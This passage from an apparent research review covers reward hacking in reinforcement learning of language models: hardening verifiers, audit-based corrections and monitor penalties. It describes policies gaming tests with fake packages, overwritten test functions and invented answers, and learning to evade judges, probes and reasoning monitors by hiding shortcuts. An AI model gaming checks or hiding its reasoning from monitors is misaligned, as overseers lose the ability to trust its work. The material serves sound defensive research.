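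Faults of this kind are common. Wang and colleagues used a model to classify the repairs made while building RSI-Forge's tasks. The model classified 66 percent of the repair records as mentioning checks that could not detect the failure they were meant to catch, and 54 percent as mentioning checks that examined a different copy of the code.

A score can pass the causality test and still be exploitable, because the test starts from good work and damages it. The video task described earlier would probably pass, since spoiling an accurate prediction increases its squared error. But nearly black frames would still score better than frames with a slightly misplaced digit. The designer needs probes to find that weakness.

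Hu and colleagues also require the progress score to rise to 1 as a reference solution advances and to fall when completed work is destroyed. They can check this because each task starts with a program that generates a complete, correct answer, turns it into input files and corrupts them in known ways. Generating a new task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and no calls to a language model. The approach excludes GPU kernels and open-ended "improve this" tasks, for which nobody knows the correct answer.

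### Using weaker models to harden a verifier

Fixing one exploit often leaves others open. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a task to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. Instead of setting one up, agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, starting a dummy process, or writing a fake program that printed the three sizes. In a wider audit, the researchers told three models to cheat on 1,860 command-line tasks, and a judge confirmed exploits on 409 of them (22 percent).

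They therefore automated the search for exploits. Their system first runs a reference solution and notes which files it changes. It then copies only such files from the agent's workspace into a separate sandbox for grading. After that, it repeats the following steps up to 15 times:

1. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
2. If a judge confirms the hack, a "fixer" model repairs the verifier, the workspace or the list of files to copy.
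3. A reviewer rejects the repair if it changes what the task requires.
4. Stored honest solutions must still pass, and a model that has not seen the verifier must be able to solve the task.
5. An accepted repair becomes the target of the next attack.

The experiment tested whether weaker models could protect a verifier from stronger ones. GPT-5.6-Luna hardened tasks from Terminal Bench and from SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra hardened tasks from KernelBench, which asks for fast GPU kernels. Three stronger models then attacked the hardened tasks. The table shows the success rate of one of them, Claude Opus 5.

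| Tasks | Version | Honest attempts (%) | Attacks without help (%) | Attacks with known exploits as hints (%) | Attacks with the verifier's code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| | Separate grader | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| | Hardened | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |
| KernelBench | Original | 98.7 | 93.1 | 67.9 | 98.1 |
| | Separate grader | 100.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 92.5 |
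| | Hardened | 98.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.1 |
| SETA | Original | 95.3 | 90.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 |
| | Separate grader | 96.3 | 62.8 | 39.1 | 95.1 |
| | Hardened | 90.3 | 35.1 | 15.9 | 74.2 |

Separating the grader provided most of the protection against attackers who could not see the verifier's code. The effect was largest on KernelBench, where the separation also moved the timer into its own process. The KernelBench results are the most relevant to continuous scores because the verifier measures speed, but the final outcome is still pass or fail, depending on whether the kernel is correct and faster than a reference.

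Attackers who could read the verifier's code still succeeded most of the time after hardening. Keeping the verifier secret therefore adds protection, at least against a model that gets only a few attempts. But a policy in training gets a score for every attempt, so it may learn what the verifier accepts without reading the code.

Repeated attacks and repairs worked better than a single large repair. Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on each separated Terminal Bench task and fixed them all at once, with the same safeguards for honest solutions. Claude Opus 5 still cheated in 83.3 percent of attempts when it had the code, compared with 63.1 percent after the repeated process. Without the safeguards, the single repair lowered the rate to 72.5 percent, but honest success fell to 83.0 percent.

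One task, a bug repair in the astronomy library Astropy, shows why repetition helps. The hacker disabled a comparison function that the tests relied on. The fixer wrote a replacement, which the hacker overwrote, so the fixer moved the comparisons into the tests themselves. The hacker then invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests and exited early, and each attack led to another repair. Claude Opus 5 later failed in all three attempts to cheat on the final version with access to the code, but succeeded in all three on the version repaired once.

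The hacker also needed to see the verifier's code during hardening. When it couldn't, Claude Opus 5 had a 91.2 percent success rate when given the code. Later rounds of hardening continued to help, but more slowly. The success rate fell from 96.1 to 76.8 percent in the first two rounds, then to 63.1 percent over the next 13.

### When stricter checks reject good work

Hardening a verifier can lower the pass rate of honest attempts. On SETA, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent. Some of the lost passes may have been undeserved, because Zeng and colleagues counted every honest attempt that earned the reward without checking how it did so. But on Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate was 91.2 percent with all three safeguards and 71.2 percent without any of them. Removing the safeguards reduced its success rate at cheating with the code by less than 6 points.

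Testing a repair on old solutions may not be enough. In one case, a repair worked on all 11 stored solutions but stopped copying a file that a new honest solution needed. The system caught the mistake only because it also had a model solve the task from scratch.

Open-ended tasks are probably harder to protect this way. Zeng and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna could solve, and the stored solutions came from weaker models and reference answers. The best solution to an open-ended task may not resemble any stored solution. A check for suspiciously good results might also have flagged the unusually efficient checksum method described earlier. Likewise, a program that finishes within microseconds may have hard-coded the answer, or it may have replaced a long calculation with a formula.

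If a verifier rejects an unusual strategy every time, training steers the policy away from that strategy, which does more harm than rejecting a few solutions at random. It is therefore usually better to examine a suspicious result more closely than to give it a zero automatically.

A verifier can also reject every correct answer because its author made a mistake. If the author derives the reference solution and the verifier in the same way, both can contain the same error, so the reference solution passes and correct answers fail. The K2 Team found that such errors were the leading cause of solvable tasks appearing unsolvable. The team now requires an independent check that substitutes the expected answer back into the original problem. Hu and colleagues require two separately written solvers to produce identical output, a rule that would be far too strict for a task with many good answers.

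Xiaomi's developers use a second agent to find faulty tests for coding tasks. One agent attempts each task four times, and the second judges the attempts against the task description. The tests may be too weak if they pass an attempt that the second agent judges wrong, or too strict if they fail one that it judges right.

This checking takes a lot of computation. In RSI-Forge, 79 percent of the accepted tasks needed at least one revision, and building a task took a median of 170 million tokens. However, nearly all the input tokens were re-reads of stored text, which takes less computation to process than new text.

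### Exploits that nobody has found

Patching fixes only the exploits that someone has noticed. Xiaomi's developers had a dedicated agent attack their training environments, repaired the faults it found and ran it again until it found no more. During training, the share of attempts confirmed as hacks stayed below 2 percent. That low rate can't be attributed to the repairs alone, because a separate grader also cancelled the reward for confirmed hacks. With about 25,000 attempts per training step, 2 percent would be 500 hacks per step.

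A large mix of environments allows many kinds of exploit, and fixing one kind does little to prevent the others. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents across 147 environments. Their audit lists leaked reference answers, solutions recoverable from the environment, lookup tables, constant answers that earn a minimum score, and delegation in tasks that require building something from scratch.

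Automated reviewers may also overestimate how well a task resists shortcuts. On 90 RSI-Forge tasks, human experts rated this resistance at 4.09 out of 5, while a panel of AI judges rated it at 4.67. One expert noticed that the supplied files described the held-out test conditions, so a program could recognise each condition instead of estimating the quantity it was supposed to find.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a task is safe. Claude Opus 5 could cheat without help on 295 of the tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested, and after hardening it failed in all three attempts on 201 of those. But an exploit that works in 20 percent of attempts will fail three times in a row about half the time, and one that works in 1 percent will do so 97 percent of the time. A policy trained with groups of 64 responses would produce the 1 percent exploit at least once in nearly half of its groups.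 Zeng and colleagues leave training on the hardened verifiers to future work.

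## Can gaming be detected and corrected during training?

Rewards alone cannot reveal gaming during training, because a pass-or-fail verifier gives the same reward to every response it accepts, whether right or wrong. To detect or correct gaming, a developer needs other information, such as audits of some responses or a monitor that reads them. In one small experiment, a model was right only 2 percent of the time after ordinary training, but 95 percent of the time when training included audits of a quarter of the accepted responses. Monitors are usually cheaper than reliable audits, but policies can learn to evade them.

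### When hacks crowd out correct responses

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses training with a fixed pass-or-fail verifier that accepts every correct response and also some wrong ones, which the paper calls hacks. The hacked share, *h*, is the fraction of accepted responses that are hacks. If the verifier accepts a fraction *a* of all responses, then a fraction *a*(1 − *h*) of all responses are correct. Suppose *a* rises from 70 to 90 percent while *h* rises from 40 to 60 percent. The average reward increases, but correct responses fall from 42 to 36 percent of the total. The reward then ranks the later policy above the earlier one, although the later policy gives fewer correct responses. Skalse and colleagues call such a score hackable.

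To find out when the hacked share grows, the paper models training as gradient flow, in which the model's weights move continuously in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. Let *G*, *H* and *N* stand for correct, hacked and rejected responses. Each group has a vector **v**, the direction in which a change in the weights raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. The hacked share grows if and only if

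$$(\mathbf{v}_H-\mathbf{v}_G)\cdot(\mathbf{v}_G-\mathbf{v}_N) + h\,\|\mathbf{v}_H-\mathbf{v}_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. The second term, hack bias, arises because hacks supply part of the reward that drives training, in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative.

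For example, suppose a simple policy chooses responses by a weighted sum of two features. The average features are (1, −1) for correct responses, (1, 1) for hacks and (0, −0.5) for rejected responses. For this kind of policy, the differences between the vectors equal the differences between the average features, so **v**_H − **v**_G is (0, 2) and **v**_G − **v**_N is (1, −0.5). Leakage is 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1, and hack bias is 4*h*. The hacked share therefore grows if it is above 25 percent and shrinks if it is below.

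The researchers simulated this policy with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each, starting from an acceptance rate of two-thirds. They varied leakage by changing the features of the rejected responses.

| Initial hacked share | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | Rise |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | Rise, then fall |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | Fall |
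| 0.3 | +1 | 1.2 | Rise briefly, then fall |
| 0.3 | −3 | 1.2 | Rise |

Two policies can start with the same number of hacks and end very differently, depending on what their rejected responses look like. A small neural network showed the same pattern for the three initial hacked shares. The condition applies only to the current moment, because the vectors change as the policy learns. But if they stay roughly constant, a larger hacked share increases the hack bias, which in turn increases the hacked share.

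Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

Graded scores change the balance between hacks and honest work. Take a single prompt with one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable weight. If their probabilities are *p*_G, *p*_H and *p*_N, their scores are *r*_G, *r*_H and *r*_N, and the average score is *r̄*, gradient flow changes the log odds of the hack against the correct response at the rate

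$$p_H(r_H-\bar r) - p_G(r_G-\bar r)$$

Suppose the correct response has a probability of 0.5, the hack 0.2 and the rejected response 0.3. With a pass-or-fail reward, the rate is −0.09, so the hacked share shrinks, because training favours whichever accepted response is more common. If the hack scores 1.0 and the correct response 0.6, the rate is +0.05 and the hacked share grows. If those scores are swapped, the rate is −0.19 and the hacked share shrinks faster than under pass or fail.

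### What the record of rewards cannot show

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that a monitor relying only on the training record detects gaming no better than chance, even if the record includes every response, probability and gradient, provided that nothing else is known about which responses are correct. Two tasks can have the same prompts and verifier even though every accepted response is correct on one and some are hacks on the other. If training starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices on both tasks, it produces the same responses, rewards and updates. The monitor therefore raises an alarm equally often on both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

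The rewards can't show which accepted responses are hacks, even when we know that some are. However we divide the accepted responses into correct ones and hacks, swapping the two labels fits the rewards equally well, so any guess about a particular response is right under one labelling and wrong under the other.

The swap also rules out a guarantee of selective control, that is, of making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. An update that achieves selective control under one labelling does the opposite under the other. Penalties for drifting from the original policy therefore cannot guarantee it. For example, if the policy has learned to favour the correct one of two accepted responses, a penalty that restores their original ratio increases errors. The researchers also simulated a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. At its heaviest weight, this penalty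 achieved selective control less than a quarter of the time under one labelling and never under the other.

These proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible labelling, including absurd ones. They show that a monitor needs some knowledge of the task, but developers usually know enough to exclude many labellings, so detection is still possible. A program that replaces its own tests is suspicious whatever its reward, and anyone who reads the code can see the replacement. The renaming check by Helff and colleagues relies on such knowledge, and the agent that found planted biases in training logs could read the responses and the rubrics.

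The assumption that the verifier accepts every correct response matters more for correction than for detection. If the verifier rejects some correct responses, an intervention can reduce both hacks and total correctness, because the rejected correct responses may disappear faster than the accepted ones spread. The analysis also assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, so it does not cover a developer who adds tests or changes the mix partway through training.

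The detection argument also applies to graded scores, since the same record of scores can fit two different accounts of true quality. But a measurement, unlike a pass, can conflict with known facts. If a kernel's measured run time is shorter than the chip needs for the arithmetic, either the timer is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work. Clipping the reward hides this evidence, so it helps to log the raw measurement too.

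### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit shows whether an accepted response is correct or a hack. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses audits to estimate the direction in which the probability of hacks rises fastest, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. This correction alone may also make correct responses less likely, because both kinds of response depend on the same weights. Before applying the correction, the method therefore removes the part that would change the total probability of accepted responses. If the step is small enough, any probability the correction takes from hacks then goes to correct responses.

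The correction must still outweigh the pressure towards hacks from the ordinary reward. If the audits cover every hack and the correction has a strength of at least *c* throughout training, the hacked share at time *t* satisfies

$$h(t) \le e^{-ct}h(0) + \frac{D}{4c}\left(1-e^{-ct}\right)$$

where *D* is the largest pressure towards hacks. If *D* is 0.4 and *c* is 1, the limit on the hacked share approaches 10 percent, and doubling the strength halves that to 5 percent.

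Auditing every response would be expensive, so the researchers also audited a random sample. If each accepted response has a 25 percent chance of being audited, each hack found counts four times. The estimated direction is then right on average, though an estimate from a single small batch can point the wrong way. The method doesn't protect against kinds of responses that auditors never examine.

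They tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with a task that replaces each of six digits with a pair. If 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, the input 112122 becomes 121221122121. The verifier checks only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also contains a hint with the correct last two digits but a mistake in the first ten, so copying it is a hack. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses per round. The table shows average results on test prompts over five runs.

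| Training | Correct (%) | Hacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| All accepted responses audited | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| A quarter audited | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| All audited, simpler correction | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| A quarter audited, simpler correction | 96.1 | 3.4 |

The simpler correction skips the step that protects acceptance. That step helped early in training. With all accepted responses audited, the model was right 85.0 percent of the time after five rounds with the step and 65.6 percent without it, but by the end of training the step gave no advantage.

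The quarter-audit runs with the full method needed only 72 audits on average, and every run with audits beat the starting model. The experiment shows that a little reliable information can reverse gaming, as Egashira and colleagues found with occasional use of a correct verifier. However, the task is tiny, the audits never make mistakes, and the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint in advance. They also did not try the more obvious use of the audits, withdrawing the reward from each hack that an audit finds, so the experiment does not show that their method is the best way to use the information.

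Audits could correct a graded score in a similar way. If each response is audited with probability *ρ*, the designer can replace an audited response's score *r* with *r* + (*q* − *r*)/*ρ*, where *q* is the quality the audit finds. Suppose a response scores 0.9 but deserves 0.3, and *ρ* is 0.25. Its score becomes −1.5 if audited and stays at 0.9 otherwise, for an average of 0.3. But such large swings add noise, and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the average advantage may be wrong even though the average score is right.

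### Penalising what a monitor flags

A monitor is a model or program that checks responses for signs of gaming. It is less reliable than an audit but needs few enough resources to run on every response. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO in three environments with known loopholes, using ten random seeds for each setting.

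| Environment | Reward | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3.0 for passing the tests, 0.5 for compiling | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical questions | 1.0 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion | Agree with the patient |
| Short biographies | Graded for number of facts, share of true facts and quality | Add many false facts |

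The monitors were either a judge model, Qwen3 235B, or a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. In the coding environment, the policy still learned to game the tests in most runs when flagged responses simply received a score penalty. Monitors with purely random errors did as well as the judge and probe or better, at the same or lower accuracy, because their errors contained no pattern for the policy to learn.

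A short calculation shows how strong a penalty must be. Count the reward for passing the tests as 1 and the penalty as *w*. If the monitor flags a fraction *d* of hacks and a fraction *f* of honest attempts, and honest attempts succeed a fraction *s* of the time, a hack earns 1 − *wd* on average and an honest attempt earns *s* − *wf*. Hacking pays more when

$$1 - s > w(d-f)$$

With a penalty of 1 and a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time on both hacks and honest responses, the right-hand side is 0.8. Hacking and honest work then have the same expected reward if the policy solves 20 percent of the problems, which was the starting rate on the hard coding problems. By the time hacking usually took hold, the rate was about 35 percent and honest attempts had the higher expected reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) applies similar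 reasoning to safety rules. If breaking a rule still increases expected reward after the penalty is counted, training can favour treating the rule as an obstacle to get around.

The inequality also suggests that easier problems should help, because they raise *s*. Wong and colleagues found that without a monitor, hacking emerged in all runs on hard problems, compared with 60 percent of runs on an easier set, where the starting success rate was 49 percent. Hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easier set. Using easier problems is less practical for open-ended tasks, which are usually hard by design.

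A judge model's accuracy before training poorly predicted its performance during training. Four judges did about equally well on a fixed test, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy once the policy trained against them. The policy trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4 percent of the test problems without gaming, compared with 12.7 percent for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

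Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also strengthened the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. When penalties were proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40 percent of runs ended with the policy giving only wrong answers. Screening is a gentler option that drops flagged responses from training without penalising them. With probes, it stopped the policy from changing its activations to avoid detection, though in some runs the policy still hacked in ways the probe had never been able to detect. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

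Wong and colleagues then combined a more sensitive threshold and easier problems with either a more capable judge or screening with a probe. On medical questions, the improved probe reduced gaming by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2, both to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. In the biography environment, the improved judge eliminated gaming, a reduction of 86.2 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only about 9. The probe had caught 68 percent of hacks in its own training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the policy trained.

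The biography result is the most relevant to continuous scores. It shows that a monitor can stop a policy from sacrificing accuracy for a higher total score, but the monitor had to be tuned to catch more gaming, which also meant more false alarms. The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reported that the improved monitors cut hacking from between 70 and 100 percent to zero. The November 2026 version reports only that some interventions reduced hacking to its level before training.

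*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) compares methods that act on flagged responses with inoculation prompting. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an invitation to exploit the loophole, and later prompts omit it. The model is supposed to associate gaming with the invitation and not do it otherwise. The experiments used Qwen3-4B in a coding environment with tests that the model could overwrite and a medical environment that partly rewarded flattery. The best interventions matched the performance of models trained without a loophole, with no significant increase in gaming. Results varied between runs, so one successful run is weak evidence that an intervention works.

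### When the policy learns to hide gaming

Subtracting a monitor's penalty from the reward produces another verifier, so the limits described above still apply. Hacks that the monitor misses keep their full reward, and developers can't tell from the rewards or the monitor's flags how many there are. Baum argues that further training may therefore reduce safety by making the policy better at evading the monitor.

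Wong and colleagues observed such evasion directly. When the judge served as the monitor, the share of hacks followed by a block of explanation rose from 5 to 29 percent, and the share that printed labelled test cases from 5 to 21 percent. Both features made a hack look more like ordinary work. Each was very weakly correlated with the judge's mistakes, so neither explains much of the evasion by itself.

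When the probe was the monitor, the policy evaded it in two stages. It first produced kinds of hacks that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activations changed so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have from the original model's activations. The policy learned this from the penalties alone.

Keeping a second judge out of training offers limited protection. When the policy trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same responses.

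Wong and colleagues trained their policy without written reasoning. When a model does write out its reasoning, a monitor can check it for signs of gaming, but penalising those signs can train the policy to stop mentioning its shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it gaming coding tasks. Adding such a monitor to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents under light training. But Wong and colleagues note that earlier work has found such penalties can fail to stop the gaming and can make the reasoning less revealing.

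Similar evidence comes from a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of hacking-related terms, fell by 61 percent, while features of the solutions associated with gaming became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

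If shortcuts also became 26 percent more common, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by about 10 percent. Counting only the mentioned ones would have suggested that gaming was declining. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, although Google studied only a small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

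A developer can still use the reasoning to decide which responses to audit, but how much each detected hack counts then matters. Suppose auditors check 90 percent of the responses that mention a shortcut and 10 percent of the others. If every hack they find counts equally, hiding a shortcut reduces its expected penalty to a ninth. The weighting in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* removes this advantage by counting a hack about 1.1 times if the response mentions the shortcut and 10 times if it doesn't. The average correction is then the same for both, provided that the auditors judge the work itself and are not misled by what the reasoning leaves out.
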